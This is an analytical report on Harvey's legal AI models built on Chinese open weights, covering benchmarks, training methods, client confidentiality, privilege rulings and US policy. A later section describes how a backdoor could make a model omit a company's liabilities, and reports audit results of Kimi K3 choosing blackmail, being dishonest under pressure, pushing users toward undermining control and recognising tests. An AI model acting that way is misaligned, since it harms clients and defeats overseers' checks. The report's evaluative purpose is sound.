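| Rank | Model | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| 2 | Muse Ember | 25.0% |
| 3 | Muse Spark Open | 25.0% |
| 4 | Wonder | 23.8% |
| 5 | Wonder Full | 23.3% |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 21.7% |
| 7 | Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% |

Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from the earlier version. If Tenet had kept its nine-point lead over plain K3 in the new version, it would have scored about 22% and come sixth.

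Muse Spark Open, a US model, is the most relevant comparison for Harvey's choice of a Chinese base model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of its weights on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights, less than a third as many as K3, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. In November, without any legal training by Harvey, it completed almost twice as many tasks as plain K3. But it took about four hours per task, compared with 43 minutes for K3, and cost $13.63 per task, more than three times as much as K3.

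On 25 November, *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成* (何, 2026) reported Harvey's announcement that a post-trained version of Muse Spark Open had passed 30% on LAB, the first result above that level. 何 doesn't say who trained it, which version of the test it took or whether customers will get it. But the best result Harvey has announced on its own benchmark now comes from an American base model, whose weights were not yet public when Harvey presented Tenet.

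It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, would have been a better base for legal work. It completed 11.7% of the tasks in Vals AI's ranking, slightly fewer than K3, though the difference of one and a half tasks may be due to chance. K3.1 Pro also cost more than twice as much per task because it used over four times as many tokens.

Closed models also caught up on APEX-Agents. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 73.4% on the corporate law tasks in Mercor's own harness, 0.6 points below Tenet's score with the help of Harvey's harness. Mercor (2026) revised the test on 8 September, partly to stop rewarding noncommittal answers, so later scores may not be comparable with Tenet's. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, but that figure also covers banking and consulting tasks.

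Artificial Analysis and Harvey added a check for hallucinations, meaning claims the source documents don't support, to the newest version of the LAB test. A memo now gets no credit if it contains a hallucination that would mislead the reader on an important point, even if it meets every criterion. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the companies added the check because Harvey's studies had found hallucinations to be a main factor in which work lawyers prefer.

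This check changes the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most among the top 15 models, but had 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria with 0.06 serious hallucinations per task, and scored 15.0%. Astra for Law 6.2, OpenAI's own model for legal work, leads with 20.8%.

Harvey has not published a hallucination rate for Tenet. The training reward Harvey describes has no separate penalty for invented facts. An invented sentence that didn't affect any criterion would have hardly lowered Tenet's score in training or in the August test, but a serious one would now cause the whole memo to fail.

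## Models for single tasks and single law firms

Tenet can hand tasks to three specialist systems that Harvey presented with it, for merger reviews, document tables and searches of a law firm's past work. Harvey tested each system separately and has published no results for using them together. The merger and table models are versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the search model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1% as many weights as Kimi K3. Tenet and the specialist systems are therefore built on models from three companies, all of them Chinese.

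### Reviewing a company before a merger

Before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers search the target's contracts and records for risks. They call this work due diligence, and the collection of documents a data room. Harvey's test, LAB Diligence, uses invented data rooms of up to 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens, about 80 times what K3 can take in at once. The one for the fictional Aravon Bridge Bank has 2,270 documents, and the rubric for grading the agent's memo has 571 criteria.

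Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence* reports that agents in LAB's standard harness read no more than 1% of a data room in any run. Seven models met an average of 23.3% of the criteria.

With Baseten, Harvey built a different harness, a recursive language model (RLM), in which one model calls others to work on parts of the input. The data room sits outside the model's context, in a Python programming session. A root agent writes code to search the documents and divide them up, then sends each portion to a sub-agent with instructions. It might give 300 leases to 30 sub-agents, with instructions to find those the landlord can end if the tenant's owner changes. The answers return to the Python session, and only what the root prints enters its context, so it can write the memo without holding the whole data room there.

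In August, Harvey reported that the best baseline met 43.8% of the criteria, GLM-5.2 in the new harness met 46.1%, and GLM-5.2 after training in that harness met 60.1%. Read in sequence, these figures suggest that the harness added two points and training added fourteen. But the step from 43.8% to 46.1% probably involved a change of model as well as harness. Harvey's follow-up compares the same models in both harnesses:

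| Change | Data rooms tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harness, average of seven untrained models | 50 | 23.3% | 62.4% |
| Training GLM-5.2 in the new harness | 20 (a separate set) | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| Training Qwen3.5-122B in the new harness | 50 | 29.9% | 63.0% |

The harness raised scores by an average of 39 points. Training GLM-5.2 added 14 points on the smaller set, but untrained GLM-5.2 scored 65.4% on the larger set, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable.

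Training mainly improved how the root managed the work. Untrained GLM-5.2 sometimes stopped early or delegated too little, so Harvey picked successful runs that covered much of the data room and trained the model to imitate them. The correlation between the number of sub-agent calls and the size of the data room then rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The training used no labelled legal knowledge. Harvey trained the smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the share of criteria met. Its coverage of the data rooms still rose from 62% to 96%, because reading more led to better memos.

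The choice of root matters much more than the choice of sub-agents. When Harvey combined four root models with three sub-agent models, the best and worst roots differed by about 38 points on average, and the best and worst sub-agents by about 8. The differences Harvey reports imply that Anthropic's Opus 5, used as a root without any training by Harvey, met about 77% of the criteria at about $7 per data room. In the standard harness, it met 42.5% at $18. The trained Qwen root met 63.0%. The most accurate arrangement may therefore be a closed model directing cheap open ones.

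When Harvey let a Qwen model's sub-agents call sub-agents of their own, the average score over 14 data rooms fell by 19 points, and in four cases the system never wrote a report. Even with Opus 5 as the root, the memo misses more than a fifth of the criteria, so a buyer's lawyers couldn't rely on it alone.

### Filling in tables from documents

In Harvey's Review Table product, a lawyer uploads up to 10,000 files and types questions as column headings. Harvey fills in each cell with an answer, its reasoning and citations. Each cell takes a separate request to a model. A table with 30 questions about 1,000 documents needs 30,000 requests, so small savings per cell add up.

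Harvey and Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses, trained GLM-5.2 inside the software that already runs this product. It searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which answers in one step. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* explains that the training documents came from public sources. Models playing typical users wrote questions about the documents, agents worked out the answers, and human experts helped check them.

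The reward for each cell was:

$$r = b\,(0.7 + 0.3\,R\,P)$$

Here $b$ is the score for a correct answer in the right format, $R$ is the share of the relevant evidence that the model cited, and $P$ is the share of its citations that support the answer. Suppose two sentences in a contract prove the answer. A model that answers correctly and cites only those two gets a reward of 1. If it also cites 18 irrelevant sentences, $P$ falls to 0.1 and the reward to 0.73, just above the 0.7 it would get with no citations. A wrong answer gets 0, regardless of its citations.

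The trained model scored 0.903 for answer quality, while Fable 5 scored 0.867 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.857. Harvey announced the 3.6-point lead over Fable 5 in August. GLM-5.2 had scored about 0.845 before training, slightly behind both closed models.

Better citations may explain the whole lead. Harvey's answer score combines correctness with citation quality, and in August Harvey reported a 12.1-point advantage in citations over the strongest baselines. If citations have the same 30% weight in the score as in the reward, that advantage would add about 3.6 points. Harvey doesn't confirm the weighting, and the strongest baseline for citations may not have been Fable 5. But the model may support its answers better than Fable 5 without being right more often. That would still help lawyers, who have to check the answers, though about 16% of the model's citations fail to support the answer.

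Harvey's August post reports a cost per cell about a tenth that of the strongest baselines. The later post reports a saving of 54.8% compared with Claude Sonnet 5. Both can be true if Sonnet 5 is much cheaper than the strongest baselines. Harvey ran every model at minimal reasoning effort because users expect quick answers, so the closed models might have scored higher with more time. The two companies that trained the model also created the test, and the other models had not been trained on its format.

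### Learning a law firm's past work

Lawyers often want to know how their firm handled something before, such as how long a non-compete clause it accepted in similar deals. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) tests models on such questions using an invented law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 46 clients, 266 matters (individual cases or deals) and about 108 million tokens of files. Two leading closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, met about half the criteria on its 250 tasks and took five minutes or more per task. They usually reasoned correctly about what they found, but stopped searching too soon. On tasks that required long lists of matters or facts, neither model ever found everything.

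Harvey worked on this problem with Engram, a startup that trains models on an organisation's own files. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* reports that Engram launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding. Engram had Qwen3.8-27B process the files in advance so that it wouldn't have to search them from scratch for every question. The model condensed them into a million tokens of organised notes, about 1% of their original length. Engram then trained the model on material the model had generated from the files, which stored some of their content in its weights. One way to do this is to let one copy of the model answer questions with access to a file, and train another copy to give the same answers without it.

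According to Harvey, studying raised the share of criteria met by more than 15% and cut the tokens used in completed tasks by 58%. Harvey also says it made the model competitive with leading closed models at a 90% lower cost per query. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Engram, claims a much larger token saving, saying Engram's models use 90% to 99% fewer tokens than leading models. Harvey's 58% figure is relative to the same model before studying, so it neither confirms nor disproves Sequoia's claim.

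Harvey also measures how many criteria points a model earns per 100,000 tokens it uses to answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{criteria points}}{\text{tokens used}} \times 100{,}000$$

The trained model scored 190.8, compared with 129.3 for the best closed model and 37.2 for models of similar size. Harvey says training tripled the score, but 190.8 is about five times 37.2, so Harvey must have used a different baseline for that claim.

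A worse answer can score higher on this measure. A model that earns 60 points with 60,000 tokens scores 100, while one that earns 30 points with 15,000 tokens scores 200. A lawyer looking for every relevant precedent would want the first answer. The measure also leaves out the tokens spent on studying. Studying is worth those tokens only if lawyers ask enough questions before the files change, and a working firm adds files every day. Pereyra and Grupen note that real collections can be several orders of magnitude larger than their invented one.

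### What a law firm would own

When Harvey announced its September funding round, it promised to help law firms "build and own their intelligence". A supplier of closed models can also offer fine-tuning, where the firm uploads examples, the supplier trains a version of its model on them, and the firm pays to use it. But the supplier keeps the weights, chooses which training methods to allow, and can retire the model. A firm with its own copy of the weights can keep the same version for years, move it to another host, or run it on its own machines.

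The firm can also choose how to train its model. Harvey trained its merger and table models inside the software they would work in. The method Harvey used for Tenet also requires the probability the model assigned to each token, which isn't available from most leading closed models.

GLM-5.2 would be a simpler base for such a model than K3. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 has a standard MIT licence with no regional limits, so a law firm would avoid K3's clauses on revenue and naming.

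A firm that owned its model's weights would still depend on Harvey's harness, which improved results more than training did in the merger tests. Unless Harvey also handed over the harness, a firm that left with its weights would have a model trained to use tools it no longer had.

Weinberg confirmed the trials in June but did not name the law firms involved. As of early December, there is no public sign of which firms took part or whether any now holds its own weights. Most firms that have announced projects are doing something else. *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that Latham & Watkins is building a product with Harvey for setting up investment funds. It will combine agents, document analysis and other tools within Harvey's platform. Harvey and Latham could later market the product, which Latham's lawyers are helping to design, to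 other firms, including Latham's competitors.

Other firms are building on closed models. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026) lists Latham, Sullivan & Cromwell and Ropes among the firms working with OpenAI. *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (Bloomberg Government) reports that Clifford Chance and Crowell & Moring have built on OpenAI's GPT, while Freshfields is working with Anthropic. These firms evidently think they can use their own knowledge without owning a model's weights.

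It is also unclear how much of that knowledge is unique. Artificial Lawyer doubts that firms have much "secret sauce", because they share documents with the other side in every deal and rivals learn from them. In its view, a firm's most distinctive asset is its relationship with a particular client on a particular kind of work. If so, the most valuable training data would also be among the most sensitive.

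### Keeping clients' information apart

When a large law firm acts for two competitors, it sets up an information barrier, or ethical wall, so that lawyers working for one client can't see the other's files. Sacra's *Glean for law* notes that document management systems enforce these walls. AI search can work with them too if the software checks a lawyer's permissions before it retrieves a file.

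Once training has stored the contents of files in a model's weights, the software can't block access to individual files, because the model uses the same weights to answer everyone's questions. If a lawyer asks what price a seller might accept, the model could draw on another client's confidential negotiations without quoting a document, and the lawyer and the firm might not notice. A filter on the model's answers could catch names and exact figures, but it would struggle with advice that uses confidential information without stating it.

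Harvey's results for firm knowledge don't address this problem. In every task at Calderwood & Harkness, the agent can use the whole file system, including all 46 clients' files. The test measures whether a model finds the right information, but not whether it withholds information from lawyers who shouldn't have it. The savings in tokens and cost therefore apply to a firm without walls between its clients' files.

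A firm could keep one shared base model and train a separate adapter for each client. The software would load an adapter only for lawyers with access to that client's files. Pereyra's example of a large firm has 10,000 clients. If each adapter added 4% to a 27-billion-weight model, as Tenet's does to K3, it would take up about 2 gigabytes, and 10,000 would take up about 22 terabytes. Storage would be affordable, but the firm would have to train and update thousands of adapters. It would also lose much of the benefit of searching across clients for precedents. Researchers have combined some compact memories of this kind without retraining, which might let a lawyer use several clients' adapters at once, but the software would still have to check every combination against the firm's walls.

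The safer choice is to train the weights only on how to do the work and keep client facts in files that the document system can lock. This could be worthwhile, since Harvey's merger model improved by learning to delegate and read thoroughly. A firm could also keep Engram's written notes and attach access rules to each one, without training on the files. Harvey reports only the combined effect of the notes and the weights, so it is unclear how much performance a firm would lose by using the notes alone.

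Barriers also change over time. If a firm takes on a client whose interests conflict with an existing client's, it can lock the relevant files the same day. If it had trained a single model on everyone's files, it would also have to go back to an earlier version or retrain without those files, whereas with separate adapters it could stop loading one of them. Training on daily use, which Applied Compute's *Build your model factory* advertises, would make new barriers harder to enforce, because lawyers' requests would keep adding client information to the weights.

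Harvey has also announced Memory, an optional product that keeps context across matters and users. According to *Harvey Moves To Institutionalize Legal Know-How With New “Memory” Tool*, law firms are helping to design the rules that govern it. At the Sequoia event, Pereyra said the larger aim was a system that improves with every client matter while protecting the client's data, and he listed this among the open problems for which Harvey wanted outside help.

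## Client confidentiality and hidden behaviour in the weights

Law firms have reason to worry that using a Chinese base model might let client files reach China, and that the model might behave in ways its users can't foresee. If an American company runs the weights, Moonshot doesn't receive the files. But any hidden behaviour is in the weights, so running them on an American machine doesn't remove it.

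### Where a client's documents would go

K3's weights are numbers in a file and can't send anything to anyone. Separate software loads them, does the calculations and passes on the results. Whoever runs that software decides which outside machines it can contact.

Neither Harvey nor Fireworks has said where Tenet would run if customers used it, but Fireworks is the likeliest host. A lawyer's request for a memo would then travel as follows:

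1. The lawyer uploads the client's documents to Harvey, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and stores them in encrypted form.
2. Harvey's harness decrypts the pages that the agent asks for and sends them to Fireworks over an encrypted connection.
3. Fireworks' chips process the readable text and return the model's next step, such as a request to open another file.
4. After dozens of these exchanges, Harvey saves the finished memo for the lawyer.

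Harvey, Microsoft and Fireworks would all handle the documents. Moonshot would not handle them, but it might learn how many tokens Fireworks had sold if the two companies share revenue. The coding company Cursor already uses a Kimi model this way. When Cursor launched Composer 2, Moonshot said in a post quoted by Willison that Cursor accesses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks.

A host that discounts recently processed input has to keep some form of the client's text between an agent's steps. Any promise to retain nothing therefore needs to specify when the host will delete that data, such as at the end of the session.

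Client information can also leave through an agent's tools. jdblecher points out in *Privileged by Design* that a search query can reveal a matter even if no document leaves Harvey. If an agent searches for two companies and the word "merger" before the deal is public, the search company receives confidential information. This can happen with GPT or Claude as easily as with Tenet, and a firm can avoid it by not using web search on sensitive matters.

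Moonshot's own service differs from a copy of K3 in the US because whatever the service's tools read can reach a company in Beijing. In a September 2026 guide for lawyers, Kimi invites them to upload agreements and connect their Gmail accounts. Its tools can also use a lawyer's signed-in browser and operate programs on the lawyer's computer. In the guide, Kimi tells lawyers to approve every filing and outgoing message but doesn't discuss client confidentiality.

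*Kimi Claw*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns about the "always-on" agents that Moonshot announced in February. These agents can observe and act on nearly everything a user does digitally, and the company that runs them is subject to Chinese law. The warning doesn't apply to Kimi weights on a US host's machines. A law firm that bans everything called "Kimi" would fail to distinguish between the agents and the weights.

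### What Harvey promises its customers

Harvey prohibits all its model suppliers from retaining customers' data, letting people review it, or training on it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Harvey AI Doubles Down on Multi-Model Strategy Amid Provider Risk Concerns*. Each customer's administrators can also switch off individual suppliers.

The ban on retention applies to the suppliers. Blockchain News reports that Harvey itself keeps uploaded documents for as long as the customer chooses, and that customers can hold their own encryption keys. If a firm withdraws its key, nobody, including Harvey, can read its stored files. But the key doesn't hide a document from the company running the model, because Harvey has to decrypt the text before the model can use it.

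Harvey's Platform Agreement of January 2026, as quoted by jdblecher, bars Harvey and its subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data for Harvey) from training any AI model on customers' content. Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025) had left room for an exception. Harvey will need one if it wants to train models on law firms' own files, presumably in a separate agreement with each firm.

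Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026) names nine outside companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic provide models, and ElevenLabs provides models and voice services. SuSea, Parallel Web Systems and RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, handle web browsing and legal research. Neither Fireworks nor Moonshot is on the list, but it dates from 10 April, four months before Harvey announced Tenet.

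If Harvey served Tenet from Fireworks, Fireworks would belong on the list of subprocessors, and customers who had signed up for notices of new ones should hear about it. jdblecher considers this weak protection, because contracts for business software usually give customers 30 days' notice and a right to object. Harvey's contracts with individual firms may include those rights. Harvey could also run Tenet on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Both companies are already on the list, so customers might get no notice that a model with a Chinese base had started processing their files.

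The administrators' switches have a similar gap because they work by supplier, and Moonshot would not be supplying anything when Tenet ran in the US. A firm that wanted to avoid Chinese weights would need a switch for Tenet itself or for base models, and Harvey has not said whether it would offer one. Harvey has also not published a model card for Tenet, as gmagazine noted. Model cards describe a model's intended uses, tests and known weaknesses.

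### Confidentiality and privilege

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything the lawyer learns while representing a client. Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It lets a client refuse an opponent's or prosecutor's demand for confidential communications with a lawyer. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that a lawyer or client prepares for a lawsuit.

The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, advises them to use informed judgement in choosing and monitoring AI tools, and to give clients "appropriate information" when a tool may process their data. This advice applies equally to GPT and Tenet. It doesn't specify whether appropriate information includes the origin of a base model, but clients can't object to the origin unless the firm mentions it.

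Many lawyers are unsure whether they may upload client documents even to American AI tools. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes this uncertainty at small Canadian firms that find ChatGPT and Claude useful.

Two US rulings from February 2026 show how the details of a service can affect privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant charged with fraud used Claude to work out defence strategies and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither privilege nor work product protection covered the roughly 31 documents. According to jdblecher's account, Rakoff denied privilege because Claude is not an attorney, because the defendant could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them to others, and because no lawyer had told him to use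 Claude. If one had, Rakoff added, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent.

On the day Rakoff announced that decision, Judge Patti in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Patti protected the ChatGPT research of a plaintiff who had no lawyer, treating ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person. The case concerned only work product, which stays protected when shared with an outsider unless it reaches an adversary or is likely to. Sharing privileged advice with an outsider generally ends the privilege.

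jdblecher argues that *Heppner* threatens every customer of Harvey. On this reading, privilege fails whenever an outside company is technically able to read the files, whatever its contract says, and Harvey's own list shows that nine companies can. The proposed remedy is to run models in sealed areas of a chip that even the cloud operator can't look into.

This probably stretches the ruling too far. The passages jdblecher quotes concern a policy that let Anthropic use and disclose the conversations, whereas Harvey's terms forbid training and its suppliers aren't allowed to keep the data. If a provider's technical access were enough to lose privilege, a law firm would also lose it by storing email with a cloud provider. Lawyers also choose Harvey and direct its work, which is the situation Rakoff suggested might be different. jdblecher's article also promotes products that use the sealed design.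 But neither case required a ruling on a law firm's use of a service like Harvey's, so firms can't be certain.

Neither ruling depends on where a model was trained. For privilege, Harvey's terms with Tenet's host matter more than Moonshot's nationality. A lawyer who uploaded the same files to Moonshot's own service would have to rely on Moonshot's terms instead.

### Faults that weights can contain

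A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or situation triggers unwanted behaviour. Someone who controls the training data can create a backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with that behaviour. In legal work, a company's name could trigger the model to leave that company's liabilities out of a memo. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they included the name.

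A model can acquire a political slant without any covert plan, either from the texts it learned from or from its developer's decisions about acceptable answers. The slant could affect a report on forced labour in a client's Chinese supply chain, or advice on sanctions, but it would hardly affect the review of an office lease in Ohio.

Insecure output usually means code with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. This is relevant to lawyers too, because Harvey's merger agents write code to search data rooms, although a sandbox without internet access limits the damage. A similar fault in legal drafting would be a contract clause that looks standard but leaves the client exposed.

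American models can have all of these faults. Outsiders can plant harmful examples in public web pages that any developer might use for training, and every developer chooses how its model answers politically sensitive questions. The particular worry about Chinese models is that a developer might add such behaviour on purpose, or under pressure from its government.

### Tests of political slant and honesty

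In November 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Moonshot released newer versions, including K2.5 and K2.6, before K3. CAISI asked K2 Thinking a set of questions in four languages and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The result in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

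A US law firm working in English would therefore probably see little of this slant, at least with the older model. A firm using it on a dispute in China might see more. But CAISI varied the language of the questions and did not test how the model responds when an English-speaking lawyer gives it Chinese documents.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared two setups of K3 itself. One was Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. The other was the published weights running on Together AI, a US host, with reasoning off and no filter.

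| Test | Moonshot's service | US-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users on topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs of the blackmail scenario in each set-up, the true rate on Moonshot's service was probably below 10%. But Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Harvey's agents use reasoning, so the second column probably doesn't predict Tenet's behaviour well.

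The audit shows that a firm can't assume that good results on Moonshot's service will carry over to a US host. Moving the weights keeps client files away from Moonshot, but it also removes Moonshot's filter. Lawyers might prefer the model without it, especially criminal defence lawyers, who have to ask about violence and drugs. On Moonshot's service, most of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive refusals got an empty answer. Without the filter, K3 refused 4% of the harmless prompts and 86.5% of the unsafe ones.

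The scenario closest to a law firm's worries gave K3 a chance to leak information. It never did so in 100 runs, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, far too high for a product with thousands of users. Agarwal also gave the model one message at a time and no tools, whereas a legal agent may work through a case file for hundreds of turns.

K3 often detected that it was being tested. It wrote this in all 100 transcripts that Agarwal read, and 53 of them mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers designed the scenarios. A model that detects a test may behave differently in real work. In the leaking scenario on the US host, however, K3 mentioned being tested in only 36% of runs, and it leaked nothing in the other runs either.

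American models didn't consistently do better. GPT-4o chose blackmail in 13% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 98%. The wide gap between the two Chinese models is a reason to test each model rather than judge it by where it was made.

### The cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3's hacking abilities before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. On 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Just Security's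 *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists the lack of guardrails among the features that have alarmed national security officials.

This test is very little help in judging K3's use in legal work. The testers told K3 to attack, gave it network access and included no defenders. They did not test whether K3 attacks anything without instructions, or whether it writes safe code for ordinary users. The more useful lesson for law firms is how to limit an agent's access. TechInformed cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations to give agents only the permissions they need, use temporary credentials, monitor the agents' behaviour and decide in advance who can stop them.

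### Whether hosting and guardrails are enough

The data company Snowflake hosts models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and has put guardrails on them. Mayank Upadhyay, its head of security and trust, thinks these precautions are enough for factual work. "I'm not going to these models to ask them cultural questions," Upadhyay told reporters, according to Semafor. Snowflake uses the models to process data, where most answers are objective.

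Much legal work fits this description. If a model extracts the end date of a lease, a lawyer can compare it with the lease. If the model runs in a sandbox with no internet access, it can't send the lease anywhere, whatever its weights contain. A firm with its own copy also knows that the model won't change unexpectedly, and can have outsiders test the exact version it uses. With a closed American model, customers have to trust the supplier on both points, and they can't inspect the weights either.

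Critics can reply that having access to the weights doesn't mean understanding them, since nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and list everything the model might do. Guardrails can block a suspicious answer, but they can't easily detect an omission. If an agent ignored a damaging contract in a data room with thousands of documents, a lawyer could discover this only by repeating much of the search. Moonshot's licence also disclaims all liability, so a client harmed by a planted trigger would have little chance of recovering money from the company that planted it.

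Harvey's training is unlikely to have removed such a trigger. Reinforcement learning changes behaviour that appears during training and affects the reward. Harvey's training cases use invented clients, so a trigger tied to a real company or government agency would probably never have appeared in them. Harvey also left K3's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter on top. The adapter could disrupt a trigger by accident, but the reward would not favour doing so.

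Kimi K2.6, the Moonshot model that graded Tenet's attempts, might also miss a political bias in Tenet's memos if it shares that bias with K3. It would still catch the omission of a particular fact, but only if a lawyer had written a criterion requiring the memo to mention that fact.

Harvey could test for slant by giving Tenet two copies of the same case file, one with a Chinese state-owned company as the opposing party and one with a Canadian company, and comparing the memos over many such pairs. It could also run the same files through a closed American model and look for risks that only one of the two models reports. These checks would find a broad bias but could miss a trigger that depends on one exact phrase.

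The remaining risk therefore depends on the work. It is small when a lawyer can check each answer against a document and nobody in China has an interest in the result. It is greater in a trade secrets case against a Chinese manufacturer, where a motive exists and an omission by the model could decide the case. Harvey could let firms send such cases to other models.

### What law firms and companies have said

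Few law firms have spoken publicly about Chinese models, and their comments often concern DeepSeek's own service. Fox Rothschild, which has more than 900 attorneys, let them use ChatGPT in early 2025 but restricted its use with client data. Mark McCreary, who is in charge of AI and information security there, saw DeepSeek as a separate problem. "It's a completely different risk for someone to make a mistake with China," he told Bloomberg, according to Above the Law. Such a mistake would mean sending files to the wrong place, which a US-hosted copy of the model would prevent. We can't infer from McCreary's remark what Fox Rothschild would think of Tenet.

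Law firms that develop their own AI mostly work with American suppliers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, according to Law Gazette's *US government’s clashes with AI pioneers over national security*. Legal software vendors may adopt open-weight models faster than these firms do. In *What Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Mean for Legal Tech*, Joyner expects lower costs and customisation to lead more vendors to use such models, though he expects American closed models to remain important. If that happens, some law firms may start using Chinese weights that a supplier chose for them.

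Bloomberg Government's *How to Keep AI From Upsetting Counsel–Client Harmony* reports that corporate legal teams want greater transparency about how their outside lawyers use AI, and predicts a surge in client policies on the subject. These legal teams also expect AI to reduce their bills. A client could therefore press its law firm to use cheaper models but forbid some of the cheapest ones.

Companies outside the legal industry are divided too. Mark Austin, a vice president at AT&T, said the company does not use any Chinese open-weight models but is examining options from DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to 观察者网. A data and AI executive at the sports merchandiser Fanatics told reporters that businesses need a better answer than refusing a model outright because it is Chinese. Both were speaking about their own companies' data, whereas a law firm would be deciding about its clients' files.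 As of early December, no firm has publicly said it would use Tenet on them.

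## Government pressure and legal duties

Law firms could lose access to Tenet if the US government restricted Chinese models. When Harvey announced Tenet in August 2026, no federal rule stopped private American companies from using Chinese open weights, and there was no public sign of one by early December. The government has instead restricted its own agencies and contractors, and two congressional committees have investigated individual companies.

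### What US rules cover

The administration seemed closest to banning Chinese models just after K3's launch. On 20 July, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the administration might ban the most advanced ones. Four days later, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was defending open models, according to Notebookcheck. By 18 November, US officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

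That article describes a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Harvey has already named its base model. The plan would matter more to Harvey's customers if it also covered companies that use a Chinese model through a supplier.

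The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a binding order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

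The order doesn't affect Tenet, but the government could issue a similar one against Moonshot. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. A council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. If DHS treated Moonshot like DeepSeek, Harvey couldn't sell civilian agencies a product that used Tenet.

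A pending defence bill would affect Tenet more directly. Section 1651 of the Senate's version would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The ban would also cover derivative models, meaning those whose weights come substantially from a restricted model through methods such as fine-tuning. Tenet would almost certainly count as one, since Harvey left K3's weights in place and trained an adapter on top. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions*).

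Zhou also describes the China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October. It would apply a similar ban to the whole federal government, and the ban would cover software built on restricted models.

Two other federal measures target Chinese AI companies but don't limit the use of their models. The Pentagon has barred Alibaba from defence contracts since 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The ban doesn't stop a private law firm from using Alibaba's Qwen weights. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). An American host can still run K3 for Harvey, but Moonshot may find it harder to train K3's successors.

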